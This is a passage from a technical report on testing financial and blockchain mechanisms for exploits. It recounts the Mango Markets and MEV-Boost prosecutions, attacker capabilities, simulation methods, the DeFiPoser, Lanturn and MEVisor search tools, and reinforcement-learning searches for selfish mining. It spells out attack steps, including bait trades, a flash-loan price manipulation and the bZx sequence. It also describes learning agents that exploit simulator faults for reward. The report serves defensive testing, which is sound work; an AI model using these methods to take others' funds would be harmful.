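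Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in 2025. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, which left open whether the trades were illegal manipulation. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding too little evidence of a false statement. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that the court found Mango had no prohibition on manipulation and no formal requirement that a borrower repay or keep enough collateral. The program had also measured the collateral's market value itself, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had made no false representation.

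Prosecutors have appealed. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, they argue in a brief filed on 22 December 2025 that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay. They also point to Mango's user guide, which told borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum "health ratio". They compare Mango's program to the software that banks use to approve loans. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

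The second case concerns the system that separates Ethereum's block builders from its validators. Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which is supposed to hide a block's contents until the chosen validator has signed for it, so that the validator cannot rearrange the trades. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how prosecutors say the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno got around this in April 2023:

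1. They set up more than a dozen validators and waited until Ethereum selected one to add a block.
2. They proposed bait transactions, which led three traders' bots to buy 25 million dollars' worth of thinly traded tokens in the hope of reselling them at once.
3. They submitted an invalid signature, which caused the system to reveal the block's contents early.
4. They replaced their own purchase with a sale, took the bots' money and left the bots with tokens that were hard to sell.

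A jury deadlocked in November 2025. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers, ruling that prosecutors had shown no material misrepresentation. According to The Jerusalem Post's report on the acquittal, she found that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". A bug in the relay, the server that passes blocks from builders to validators, released the block's contents. The brothers had put false values in the block's header, but these did not affect the relay's behaviour, according to *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026).

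This acquittal is probably final. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked. Eisenberg's jury did reach a verdict, so an appeals court could restore that verdict without a second trial.

Neither judge decided whether the strategy was an exploit in a tester's sense. Clarke stressed that she was not ruling on whether the conduct was right or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not charged. Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* covers another case, in which a man accused of taking 53 million dollars from the exchange Uranium Finance also argues that he did nothing malicious with its code.

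Both strategies raised profits and damaged something the system was built to do, as the power researchers' test requires. Mango's lenders lost their funds, and block builders could no longer count on MEV-Boost to keep their trades private. It is less clear that the strategies were repeatable, because Eisenberg took most of the available funds at once and the makers of MEV-Boost released a fix within 24 hours. A tester should therefore ask whether a strategy would work again from the same starting position, since a test that required regular use would miss exploits that empty a system at the first attempt.

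Loss to others is also harder to use as a measure in the Peraire-Bueno case, because the losers were bots built to profit at other traders' expense. Somebody who cares mainly about ordinary users might count the bots' loss as a benefit. The damage to the privacy of blocks is the better measure because it doesn't depend on sympathy for the bots.

Ethereum fined the brothers' validator for the invalid signature. At a hearing before the acquittal, Clarke asked whether such a penalty operates like a rule, and a defence lawyer replied that it was only a "disincentive". In a simulation, the tester should treat a penalty as a price, because an attacker can choose to pay it. A penalty deters only if it costs more than the attacker stands to gain. The designers should decide separately, in writing and before launch, whether paying it is acceptable.

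### What the attacker can do

A claim that a mechanism has no exploit means little without a description of the attacker, because most mechanisms are safe against an attacker who is slow and has little capital or information. The description should cover at least the attacker's capital, borrowing, information, speed and number of accounts.

An attack can require far more capital than it costs. If the pool from the earlier examples, with 100 ether and 200,000 dollars, charges a fee of 0.3 percent per trade, an attacker has to put in about 83,000 dollars to double the price of ether. If they sell the ether back before anyone else trades, they recover all but about 350 dollars. Another program that reads the pool's price between the two trades will value ether at twice its usual price. A tester who gave the attacker 10,000 dollars would never see this manipulation, even though it costs far less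 than 10,000 dollars.

Borrowing can remove the capital limit. In a flash loan, a blockchain program lends money on condition that the borrower repays it within the same transaction. If the borrower fails to repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no collateral or credit check. With a flash loan, the attacker in the example needs only the 350 dollars and the loan fee. For any mechanism on a blockchain that offers such loans, it is sensible to assume that an attacker can use as much money as the lending programs hold, provided the attack fits into one transaction.

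The attacker's information matters just as much. In the study that introduced the three-part test, the simulated attacker saw only readings from its own connections to the grid. A successful attack is more worrying when it needs so little information. The Peraire-Bueno scheme depended on seeing a block's contents early, so a tester who assumed that MEV-Boost kept those contents secret would have ruled the attack out before starting. It is safer to let some simulated attackers see information that the system is supposed to hide, and to report their gains separately.

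How a trader gets to act first depends on the market. On the London Stock Exchange, a few millionths of a second decide who wins a race, while on Ethereum the advantage comes from the right to order transactions, which the brothers acquired by running validators. In both cases the tester should set how often the attacker acts first, since an attacker who always does so in a simulation may have a power that nobody has in the real market.

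Extra accounts can break a mechanism that is sound when each person has only one. In the second-price auction where the best bids are 10 and 7, the winner pays 7. If the seller secretly bids 9.90 from a second account, the winner pays 9.90. The auction is still strategyproof for each bidder, but a seller with two accounts can take almost all of the winner's surplus. Eisenberg's scheme also needed a counterparty, so he traded against himself.

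The number of attackers is a further setting, because adding strategic agents can change how profitable a strategy is for the first one.

Testers should search for exploits with both strong and weak attackers. A proof that a mechanism resists the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones, because a strong attacker can do everything a weak one can. But a search using only the strongest attacker may miss a simple exploit that a learning agent would have found with one account, because more accounts and more information give the agent many more combinations to try. For each exploit they find, testers should reduce the attacker's powers until the profit disappears. This shows the least capital, information and access that the exploit needs, which also helps to decide how urgent a repair is.

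### Three kinds of simulation

The most faithful option is to copy the live system. Anyone can copy a public blockchain's current state onto a private machine and run the real programs there with pretend money, which reproduces the rules exactly, including any bugs. The copy doesn't include the other participants, though, and replaying their past trades doesn't show how they would react to the attacker. A strategy that depends on frightening other investors into selling would fail in such a copy even if it worked in reality.

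An agent-based market fills this gap with simulated participants. Dwarakanath and colleagues used ABIDES, a stock exchange simulator with several kinds of trader. Market makers continuously offer to buy and sell. Fundamental investors buy when the price is below their noisy estimate of the share's value, and momentum investors buy when a short-term average of the price is above a long-term one. Consumer investors place one order a day, choosing at random whether to buy or sell and how much.

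In their experiment, the exchange and a market maker learned, and the rest followed fixed rules. When two agents learn at once, each faces an opponent that keeps changing, so the researchers alternated between them, updating one while holding the other's policy fixed. A tester could use the same arrangement with an attacker as one of the learners.

The other traders are easy to exploit because they follow fixed rules. An attacker could buy enough to raise the short-term average price, then sell to the momentum investors who buy in response. Real momentum investors might fall for this once or twice, but the simulated ones will fall for it every time. Consumer investors in ABIDES trade at any price, so an attacker who became the only one quoting could charge them almost anything. Such profits show that the simulated traders are naive, and the tester has to check whether the attacks still make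 money when the victims can learn or leave.

A simplified model reduces the market to a few equations. It runs fast enough for millions of attempts, and a solver can sometimes find the best attack exactly. But it leaves out details the modeller thought unimportant, such as a delay between two trades, and exploits often depend on such details. A practical sequence is to search in the simple model, try the promising strategies against simulated traders, and then run those that still work on the copied system. This sequence misses exploits that depend on details the simple model omits, so part of the search should start on the copied system.

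### Agents that exploit the simulator

A fault in the simulation can be a learning agent's easiest source of reward. Deep hedging provides a well-understood example. A bank that has sold an option (a contract whose payoff depends on a future share price) trades the shares to offset its risk. In deep hedging, a neural network learns how to make those trades from simulated prices.

Simulated prices usually rise or fall on average, and this drift is very hard to estimate. For a share whose yearly returns vary by about 20 percentage points, ten years of data leave a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way on the average return. The network is trained as if the estimate were exact. If simulated shares rise faster than real ones, it learns to buy more of them than the hedge requires and profits from the rise. Its results in the simulation look excellent, but part of its strategy depends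 on the estimation error.

Hans Buehler, Phillip Murray, Mikko Pakkanen and Ben Wood proposed a remedy in 2021. They first train an agent with nothing to hedge, so that it learns only to profit from the simulated prices. They then use its gains to reweight the simulated price paths, giving less weight to those on which the agent did well.

A one-step example shows why this works. Suppose a simulated price rises by 1 with probability 0.55 and falls by 1 with probability 0.45. The agent maximises the average of −e^(−gain), a standard objective for someone who dislikes risk, and its best choice is to hold about 0.10 shares. Each path then gets a weight of e^(−gain):

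- rising paths: 0.55 × 0.905 ≈ 0.498
- falling paths: 0.45 × 1.106 ≈ 0.498

After reweighting, a rise and a fall are equally likely and the drift is gone. The method also works with many steps and many assets. At the agent's best strategy, no small extra trade can improve its objective or, equivalently, every extra trade has an average gain of zero under the new weights. When trading has costs, some drift may remain, but too little to cover them. Buehler and co-authors found that networks trained on the reweighted prices learned a cleaner hedge, which was more robust to errors in the original simulator.

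If outside prices have no exploitable drift, an agent cannot profit on average just by holding an asset. Someone testing a mechanism then knows that a steady profit comes from the mechanism's rules or from some other fault in the simulator. The method reweights price paths that are fixed in advance, so it suits outside prices that the attacker cannot move. It cannot remove exploitable drift from prices inside the mechanism, because those respond to the attacker's own trades.

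Another fault, unrelated to drift, arises when a simulator calculates an agent's final wealth by multiplying its holdings by the last price, as many do. Suppose an agent already owns 50 ether and spends 10,000 dollars in the example pool, without fees, just before the simulation ends. The price rises from 2,000 to 2,205 dollars, and the agent's wealth appears to grow by 10,750 dollars. If it had to sell all its ether into the pool, it would end up no richer than if it had not made the purchase. The tester can remove this false profit by valuing holdings at what a sale would fetch.

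Mango Markets made much the same error in its real program, which valued collateral at a price that the collateral's owner had inflated. A false profit in one simulation can thus be a real exploit in another system, and the only way to tell is to find out which program made the calculation. The exploit is real if the mechanism's own code made it, but if the simulator's scoring code did, the tester should fix the simulator.

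### Checking the test

The most direct way to check a discovered strategy is to run its exact sequence of actions on a private copy of the real system's code and compare the profit with the simulator's figure. This is nearly conclusive for an attack that fits into a single transaction, because nobody else can act in the middle of it. For an attack that takes days, testers can confirm that the rules permit each step but not how other people would respond. Testers should avoid trying strategies on the live market, where other people's money is at stake and competing bots may copy them.

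Testing a strategy on held-out data helps distinguish a real exploit from a lucky result. Suppose a search tries 1,000 worthless strategies on 100 days of records, and each strategy's daily result varies by about 100 dollars around zero. The best of them will appear to earn about 32 dollars a day. On 100 new days its average will fall back towards zero, whereas a real exploit's profit should persist. The new data should come from a later period than the training data, and in an agent-based market they should include simulated traders that were absent from the attacker's training.

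These two checks catch false alarms. To find out how often the search misses exploits, a colleague can plant a flaw in a copy of the mechanism, for example by making it read a price from a small pool. The search team then runs its usual procedure without knowing what the flaw is. If the team misses the planted flaw, finding nothing in the real mechanism is weak evidence of safety.

One planted flaw proves little, so it is better to plant many of varying difficulty. If a search finds all of 20 planted flaws, its true detection rate for such flaws is very likely above 86 percent, since a search with a lower rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of finding every one. This figure applies only to flaws like the planted ones. People tend to plant flaws they can imagine, but the most important exploits may be ones nobody imagined. It helps to include the flaws behind past attacks, such as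 those on Harvest and Mango, because the designers of those systems overlooked them.

The opposite control, a case with no exploit, is just as useful. In a single second-price auction against fixed bids, no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than their true value. If the search appears to find a profitable deviation there, the error is in the simulator or in how the tester measures profit.

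### A sample specification

In an example marketplace, AI agents buy and sell data-cleaning jobs. A buyer's agent posts a job with a maximum price, and sellers' agents submit sealed offers. The lowest offer wins, and the buyer pays the second-lowest offer plus a 2 percent fee to the marketplace. Sellers' ratings determine whether they may bid for large jobs. The thresholds in the specification below are illustrative.

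| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Each job goes to the qualified seller with the lowest cost; prices reflect genuine offers; ratings reflect finished work |
| Health scores | Share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves; average profit of large buyers, small buyers, established sellers and new sellers; gap between ratings and true quality |
| Baseline | The same participant with one account, offering its true cost or stating its true maximum, with the same jobs and random events |
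| Exploit | Excess profit above 50 dollars a day after fees and penalties, and a fall of at least 1 percent in gains from trade, 5 percent in any group's profit or 5 percent in the accuracy of ratings, in at least 19 of 20 fresh runs from the same starting position |
| Permitted conduct | Undercutting a rival, refusing jobs and reselling spare capacity, even when a competitor loses money |
| Attacker A | One account, 1,000 dollars, public information, ordinary speed |
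| Attacker B | 50 accounts on both sides of the market, 100,000 dollars including loans, full knowledge of the code |
| Attacker C | As B, but also sees sealed offers and can always submit last |
| Simulation | The marketplace's real code for matching, payment and ratings; 200 buyers and 60 sellers, half with fixed rules and half learning; job and cost data from the first eight weeks of a 12-week pilot |
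| Checks on findings | Replay on a private copy of the full system; the last four weeks of pilot data; new simulated participants that can learn or leave |
| Checks on the search | 20 planted flaws unknown to the search team; one auction with fixed rival offers where honest offers are known to be best |
| Example of a planted flaw | No check on linked accounts. The best genuine offers are 6 and 8 dollars, so the winner should receive 8. The buyer enters a false offer of 6.50 from a second account and pays 6.50 |
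| Report | Every exploit with the least capital, information and number of accounts it needs; the number of attempts by each method; every planted flaw the search missed |

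## Finding profitable trading cycles with graph search and solvers

The easiest exploits to search for systematically are cycles of ordinary trades that end with more of the starting asset than they began with. This search requires only a list of assets and their exchange rates. Including loans, deposits and other actions takes more work, because someone has to describe those actions to the search program or give it the real code to run.

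### Cycles in a graph of exchange rates

A graph can represent a market, with each asset as a point and each available trade as a link from the asset a trader gives up to the asset they receive. If one A buys 2 B, one B buys 3 C, and one C buys 0.17 A, then a trader who starts with one A and completes the cycle ends with 2 × 3 × 0.17 = 1.02 A. That is a gain of 2 percent before accounting for fees and the trades' effect on prices.

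Multiplying out every possible cycle soon becomes hopeless. If every pair of 25 assets traded directly, there would be more than 10²³ cycles to check. Logarithms offer a way round this because they turn products into sums, and fast algorithms exist for finding the route with the smallest sum. Each link gets a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its rate:

- A to B: −ln 2 ≈ −0.69315
- B to C: −ln 3 ≈ −1.09861
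- C to A: −ln 0.17 ≈ 1.77196

The weights add up to about −0.0198. A cycle's rates multiply to more than one exactly when its weights sum to less than zero, so we can find a profitable cycle by searching for a negative-weight cycle.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight from a starting point to every other point. It sets the starting point's total to zero and the others to infinity, then goes through all the links in rounds. Whenever reaching a point through a link gives a lower total, the algorithm updates that point's total and records the link. With n points, a route that visits no point twice has at most n − 1 links, so the totals should settle within n − 1 rounds. If another round still lowers a total, the graph contains a negative cycle, which can be found by following the recorded links backward.

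In the example, the first round gives B a total of −0.69315 and C a total of −1.79176, and lowers A's total from zero to −0.0198. Every later round lowers all three totals by 0.0198. In a graph of three points, the third round would change nothing if there were no profitable cycle. Since it still lowers the totals, the algorithm reports a cycle. For 25 assets and 94 links, the procedure takes at most 25 × 94 = 2,350 checks.

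A tester accounts for fees by multiplying each rate by the share of the trade that remains after the fee. A fee of 0.3 percent per trade cuts the gain in the example to about 1.1 percent, and a fee of 0.66 percent removes it.

The rates hold only for very small trades, so the program also has to choose an amount. Suppose the rates above come from three constant-product pools holding 1,000 A and 2,000 B, 2,000 B and 6,000 C, and 6,000 C and 1,020 A. Without fees, a trader who sends d units of A round the cycle gets back 1,020d/(1,000 + 3d). The profit peaks at 0.033 units when d is about 3.3, a gain of 1 percent instead of the 2 percent implied by the starting rates. It falls to zero when d is about 6.7. A program can find the peak by raising the amount until the profit stops growing. It then updates the rates and looks for another negative cycle.

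### DeFiPoser

*On the Just-In-Time Discovery of Profit-Generating Transactions in DeFi Protocols* (Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to Ethereum and compared it with a more general one. Its two tools, together called DeFiPoser, could each choose from 96 actions involving 25 assets. These actions were trades on the exchanges Uniswap and Bancor, and conversions between two dollar-pegged tokens at the lending program MakerDAO. Zhou and colleagues ran the tools on Ethereum's records from 13 December 2019 to 12 May 2020 and checked the strategies they found by executing them on a private copy of the blockchain.

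The graph version uses Bellman-Ford and takes each profitable cycle as soon as it finds one, so it can miss a more profitable one. In one block, it took a cycle worth 0.11 ether, and the resulting price changes eliminated an overlapping cycle worth 0.20 ether.

The other version uses an SMT solver, a program that tests whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For a given sequence of actions, the conditions specify the starting balances, how each action changes them, and that the trader must end with at least Z more ether and no less of anything else. The solver then searches for trade amounts that meet these conditions. If it finds some, the tool raises Z tenfold and runs the solver again. Once no amounts work, the tool narrows Z down by binary search.

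The two-pool arbitrage from the beginning of the report, which has a best profit of about 238 dollars, illustrates the procedure. The solver would find a target of 100 dollars feasible and 1,000 infeasible. It would then find 550 and 325 infeasible and 212.50 feasible, and the search would keep narrowing the range around 238.

When the solver rejects a sequence, it has proved that no amounts reach the target with that sequence in the model. But it can check only a small share of the possible sequences. The 96 actions form 7.4 billion sequences of two to five steps, which Zhou and colleagues reduced to 600 with pruning rules. For example, a strategy had to start and end with ether, and it could not split into branches or immediately reverse a trade on the same market. Zhou and colleagues could not measure how much profit they missed by discarding the other sequences.

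| | Graph version | Solver version |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies it can express | Cycles of trades | Sequences of encoded actions that pass the pruning rules |
| Choice in each block | One cycle after another | The most profitable sequence |
| Revenue over 150 days | 4,103 ether (1.64 million dollars) | 1,552 ether (0.62 million dollars) |
| Largest single strategy | 81.3 ether | 22.4 ether |
| Average time per block | 6.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
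| Length of program | 300 lines | 2,300 lines |

The simpler tool earned more than twice as much, partly because it could combine several cycles in one block. The solver version also lost revenue to errors in its model, which predicted 3,577 ether, but the strategies yielded only 1,552 when Zhou and colleagues ran them on the real programs. These figures are probably too high for a working bot, since they depend on the trader always getting ahead of other transactions and having no competitors.

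Zhou and colleagues pruned so heavily because they wanted to trade in real time. Ethereum added a block about every 13.5 seconds, and a transaction needed roughly three of those seconds to reach the miners. Someone testing a mechanism before launch has no such deadline, so they could let the solver run for days and keep many sequences that DeFiPoser threw away.

### The bZx attack

On 15 February 2020, a trader gained about 1,194 ether, then worth some 477,000 dollars, by exploiting bZx, a program for trading with borrowed money. Lenders to bZx lost about 4,338 ether. The attack combined several programs in one transaction:

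1. The trader paid ether into bZx to open a bet, enlarged with borrowed money, that ether would fall against WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin.
2. To set up the bet, bZx used its lenders' ether to buy WBTC on Uniswap, which pushed up the price of WBTC there.
3. The trader borrowed WBTC from another lending program, Compound, against ether, and sold it on Uniswap at the inflated price.

Before the bet, a trader could borrow 0.0170 WBTC on Compound against one ether, and one WBTC sold for 44.15 ether on Uniswap. Borrowing and selling would therefore have turned one ether into 0.75. The cycle is profitable only when the Uniswap price rises above 58.8 ether, so a graph of the rates before the attack contains no negative cycle for this trade. The graph also cannot represent the bet, because the trader receives no asset in return for the link to point to.

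The solver version can include such a step because its equations can describe any change in balances, including the effect of a bZx bet on Uniswap's price. Zhou and colleagues added the bet and the Compound loan to the model and ran the tool on past blocks. It found that the attack was already possible in a block from 8 December 2019, 69 days before anyone carried it out. The attack would have yielded the most, 2,291 ether, about a day before it actually happened.

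The researchers knew which two actions to add because the attack had already happened. Their result shows that a solver can work out the order and amounts once the model includes the right actions, but not that it would have drawn anyone's attention to bZx. The designers of bZx would have been better placed to choose those actions, since they knew what the program could do and where it traded, but they would still have had to model Uniswap and Compound.

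A measure from 2025 could help designers see how much they depend on other programs. Priyadarshini and Bartoletti (2025), in *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions*, compare the most a new program can lose in two situations:

interference = 1 − (loss if the attacker can call only the new program) / (loss if the attacker can call every program)

Suppose a program gives away 100 tokens but keeps a 30 percent fee, and reads the fee from a second program that anyone can change. An attacker who can call only the first program gets 70 tokens. One who can also set the fee to zero gets all 100. The interference is 0.3, the share of the loss that depends on the second program. A score near one would mean that almost all of the possible loss comes through other programs, such as an exchange used as a price source. The score is accurate only if the tester finds the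 largest loss both with and without access to the other programs.

The earlier warning that miners might rewrite recent blocks to capture a large profit also applies to the bZx case. Zhou and colleagues calculated that a miner with 10 percent of Ethereum's computing power would gain by rewriting blocks if the opportunity was worth more than four block rewards. At its peak, the bZx attack was worth 874 block rewards. The threshold of four does not apply to today's validators.

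### Searching by running the real code

Lanturn, a tool by Babel, Javaheripi and colleagues (2023), uses no hand-written equations. It generates a list of concrete transactions, runs them on a simulated copy of the blockchain, and measures the profit. An adaptive algorithm uses the results so far to choose the amounts and order to try next. Lanturn can also insert new transactions among those of other users, so it can search for sandwich trades, which DeFiPoser left out.

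Lanturn runs the programs' actual machine code, so it avoids the translation errors that cost DeFiPoser's solver more than half of its predicted revenue. Babel and colleagues tested Lanturn on three exchange programs and the lending program Aave. It rediscovered well-known strategies, found some that nobody had documented, and consistently extracted more value than bots had taken in practice.

*MEVisor* (Chen and Luo, 2026) later reported less favourable results for Lanturn on profitable arbitrage and sandwich trades from 2023. The paper removed two assumptions that had raised Lanturn's profits: that the attacker also earns the reward for producing the block, and that the attacker has time to trade on an outside exchange. Lanturn then earned only 1 percent more revenue than the original arbitrage traders and matched the revenue of the sandwich bots. The comparison was narrow because Lanturn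 started from the route of each past trade, which left little to improve except the amounts. Lanturn was also slow, averaging 116 seconds per arbitrage search.

*FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2024) is a compromise between using equations and using real code. It replaces each program with approximate formulas, searches those for a profitable attack, and refines them when they prove inaccurate. It was tested on 18 cases, 16 of them real programs that had already suffered flash-loan attacks, and it constructed working attacks for 16 of the 18. Like a test with planted flaws, this is good evidence that the tool can find known types of flaw.

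The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) groups MEVisor with constraint-based search and Lanturn. MEVisor's main advance is speed. It translates exchange programs into code for a graphics processor, which can test thousands of candidate trading cycles at once. A genetic algorithm keeps the most profitable candidates, combines parts of them, and randomly changes their amounts and routes. A graph of the available trades prevents changes that would break a cycle. MEVisor then replays the best candidate on a private copy of Ethereum, which removes false alarms.

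In Chen and Luo's tests, MEVisor handled 3.4 million transactions per second in arbitrage searches, compared with about 30 for Lanturn. On blocks from the first three months of 2025, it found opportunities worth 1.12 million dollars after fees. A single arbitrage of four trades accounted for 753,000 dollars of this, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical quarter would yield. Of the 6,618 arbitrage opportunities that brought in any revenue, only 229 covered their transaction fees, and 210 of those had just two trades.

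### What these searches miss

MEVisor is faster but searches a narrower range of actions. It builds its strategies from token swaps, so it could not have found the bZx attack, which needed a loan and a leveraged bet. A tester should therefore compare the tool's list of actions with everything the mechanism lets a participant do, because the search does not test actions missing from the list.

These tools also look for an immediate profit, within a single transaction or a short group of them. In the example marketplace for data-cleaning jobs, a seller might do small jobs at a loss for weeks to earn a high rating, then deliver worthless work on large ones. A search that scores each short sequence by its immediate profit would discard the small jobs because they lose money. Searching longer sequences takes much more computation, since each additional step multiplies the number of DeFiPoser's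 possible sequences by about 90.

The tools rank strategies by profit alone, so a tester still has to separate exploits such as the bZx attack from ordinary arbitrage, which made up most of what DeFiPoser's graph version found. The best profit found is only a lower limit on what an attacker could take. Establishing an upper limit requires a proof, which is the subject of *Certifying optimal MEV strategies with Lean* (2025).

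Finally, the searches hold everyone else's behaviour fixed, but Allen and colleagues note that many traders often compete for the same opportunity. This competition reduces what the winner keeps but not what the victims lose, so a tester shouldn't dismiss an exploit because rivals would compete away the profit. Victims' reactions can matter more, because lenders who see an attack that takes several days may withdraw their money before it succeeds.

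## Testing blockchain reward rules with reinforcement learning

A blockchain's reward scheme is harder to search for exploits than a set of exchanges, because an attacker may have to lose income for weeks before deviating from the protocol becomes profitable. It is also a good test of reinforcement learning, because mathematicians had worked out the optimal attack on Bitcoin's rewards before anyone trained an agent to find it.

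### Block rewards and selfish mining

Bitcoin miners compete to solve a computational puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and receives a subsidy of newly created bitcoins plus the transaction fees. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power finds about 10 percent of the blocks, and the designers intended it to earn the same share of the rewards. Most miners join pools, whose members share their income.

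Two miners sometimes extend the same block at nearly the same time, which splits the chain into two branches. Miners are supposed to work on the longest branch they know of, or on the one they received first if two are equally long. Blocks on the abandoned branch earn nothing. After every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that blocks arrive every ten minutes on average.

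Many people believed that a pool with less than half of the computing power could not earn more than its share. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that it could, by a strategy they called selfish mining. The pool keeps a new block secret and mines on top of it, while everyone else keeps working on the old public branch. What it does next depends on who finds the next block:

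- If the pool finds it, the pool is two blocks ahead and goes on mining in secret. When the others come within one block, it publishes its whole branch, which is longer, so they abandon theirs.
- If the others find it, the pool publishes its own block at once. The two branches are now tied, and the next block decides which survives.

The pool loses some of its blocks in ties, but the honest miners lose more. If α is the pool's share of computing power and γ is the share of honest miners who work on its branch in a tie, the pool's share of the rewards is:

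R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

For a pool with 40 percent of the power and no support in ties, α is 0.4 and γ is 0. The numerator is 0.4 × 0.36 × 1.6 − 0.064 = 0.1664, and the denominator is 1 − 0.4 × 1.64 = 0.344. The pool therefore earns about 48.4 percent of the rewards. Of every 100 blocks that miners find, the pool finds 40 and loses about 6, while the others find 60 and lose about 24. The surviving chain contains 34.1 of the pool's blocks and 36.4 of the others'.

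At first the pool earns only 34 blocks in the time honest mining would have earned it 40. So many blocks go to waste that the first adjustment period lasts about 20 days instead of 14. The software then makes the puzzle easier, blocks arrive at the normal rate again, and the pool collects 48 percent of them. In this example it has made up its early loss after about 34 days.

Selfish mining earns a pool more than honest mining in the long run if the pool's share of mining power, α, is greater than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ), where γ is the share of honest mining power that builds on the pool's branch in a tie. This threshold is one third if γ is zero, one quarter if γ is one half, and zero if γ is one. Eyal and Sirer warned that a well-connected pool could win almost every tie by spreading its block through the network faster. They proposed that miners choose at random between equally long branches,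 which would fix γ at one half and the threshold at one quarter.

The original selfish mining strategy is profitable but not optimal. *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin* (Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar, 2015) treats the choice of strategy as a Markov decision process, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Its algorithm computes a strategy as close to optimal as the user wants.

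### How SquirRL searches

Exact methods of this kind soon need too much memory, because they store a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. They also require everyone except the attacker to behave in a fixed way. *SquirRL* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) is a tool that uses deep reinforcement learning instead. A neural network estimates the value of each action, so the program doesn't need a table of all states.

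Most of the work goes into the environment, a simulation of the blockchain and its reward rules. In the Bitcoin version, a new block appears at each step, and a miner with a share α of the power receives it with probability α. Blocks reach everyone instantly. The agent chooses among four actions:

- adopt: give up the private branch and mine on the public one
- override: publish just enough private blocks to overtake the public branch
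- match: publish just enough to create a tie
- wait: keep mining without publishing

Sapirshtein and colleagues proved that a lone attacker on Bitcoin cannot do better with any action outside the set they modeled. No such proof exists for a new protocol, so its designer has to guess which actions matter.

The full state of a blockchain is the tree of all its blocks, which grows forever. Hou and colleagues compress it into features that determine a position's value: how likely each branch is to win, what it would pay, and which actions are available. For Bitcoin, three values are enough: the lengths of the private and public branches since the split, and a label showing whether the honest miners have just found a block, a tie is in progress, or neither.

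The agent's objective is its share of all block rewards, and the simulation ignores fees. With several attackers, each one receives a score at every step:

score = (1 − α) × own blocks − α × other miners' blocks

An honest miner scores zero on average. The selfish pool in the earlier example would score 0.6 × 34.1 − 0.4 × 36.4, or about 5.9 per 100 blocks found.

Hou and colleagues used a deep version of Q-learning for experiments with a lone attacker. In one test, it settled on a strategy after roughly 100,000 steps, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, took about ten times as many. They still chose PPO for experiments with several attackers, because Q-learning can fail when rivals are learning too.

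They recommend starting with one attacker among honest miners, which shows the most an attacker with a given amount of mining power could gain. Adding a second attacker shows whether the best lone strategy still works against an opponent who can respond to it. Using three or more shows whether attacking is still profitable once many miners try it.

### Checking the agent against known answers

When ties were split evenly, the agent mined honestly if it had less than 25 percent of the mining power, and above that it came within 1 percent of the optimal reward. *A Deep Dive into Blockchain Selfish Mining* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) puts the threshold for an optimal attacker slightly lower, at about 23.2 percent, so the agent may have missed a very small profit just below 25 percent. A designer could still have used the agent to find out correctly whether a serious attack exists, but finding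 the exact threshold requires an exact method.

The agent could also handle changes in a miner's share of the mining power as other miners come and go, whereas the earlier calculation of the optimum assumes a constant share. Hou and colleagues trained an agent on random fluctuations and tested it on five weeks of data from four cryptocurrencies in autumn 2019. The attacker started with 40 percent of the mining power in each. The figures below are average shares of the rewards over 100 runs, with standard deviations.

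| Currency | Honest mining | Eyal and Sirer's strategy | Optimum for constant power | SquirRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 39.8 ± 0.8% | 54.0 ± 1.6% | 56.6 ± 1.8% | 58.5 ± 1.9% |
| Monacoin | 40.7 ± 0.7% | 55.2 ± 1.7% | 59.4 ± 2.0% | 60.2 ± 2.0% |
| Vertcoin | 40.6 ± 0.7% | 55.4 ± 1.4% | 59.7 ± 2.0% | 60.2 ± 2.0% |
| Litecoin | 40.8 ± 0.7% | 56.4 ± 1.6% | 60.3 ± 1.9% | 60.8 ± 2.2% |

SquirRL has the highest average in every row, but its results overlap with those of the constant-power strategy. An average of 100 runs is much more precise than a single run, so the 1.9-point gap for Bitcoin is probably real, while the half-point gaps for Vertcoin and Litecoin could be chance. All the runs for a currency use the same five weeks of data, so another period might give a different ranking.

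A second check used an attack in which two mining pools each send some members to sabotage the other. The infiltrators collect a share of the rival pool's income but withhold any complete solution they find. Game theorists had already calculated the equilibrium, and two learning agents came within 0.01 of it.

### Several attackers and a flaw in the model

In the first experiments with two attackers, the learning agent earned slightly less than its fair share when each attacker had 20 percent of the mining power. It would have done so even if it had mined honestly. This was strange because an attacker who can copy an honest miner should never do worse than one.

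The cause was a standard assumption from cryptography, the "rushing adversary", which sees what the honest parties do before it chooses its own move. Researchers use it to represent the worst case. Hou and colleagues had followed this practice by making the honest miner part of the environment, so the attackers always acted after it. The extra information can only help a single attacker, but when there are two, it also helps the rival, and neither can move as early as an honest miner.

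They illustrate the problem with a voting game. Players A, B and C each vote for 0 or 1, and C's payoff is the number of votes for the winning option. A votes at random. If the attackers, B and C, see A's vote first, B can always vote the other way, and C gets exactly 2. If A's vote is secret, B cannot do this reliably. All three then agree a quarter of the time, which raises C's average payoff to 2.25 even though C also has less information.

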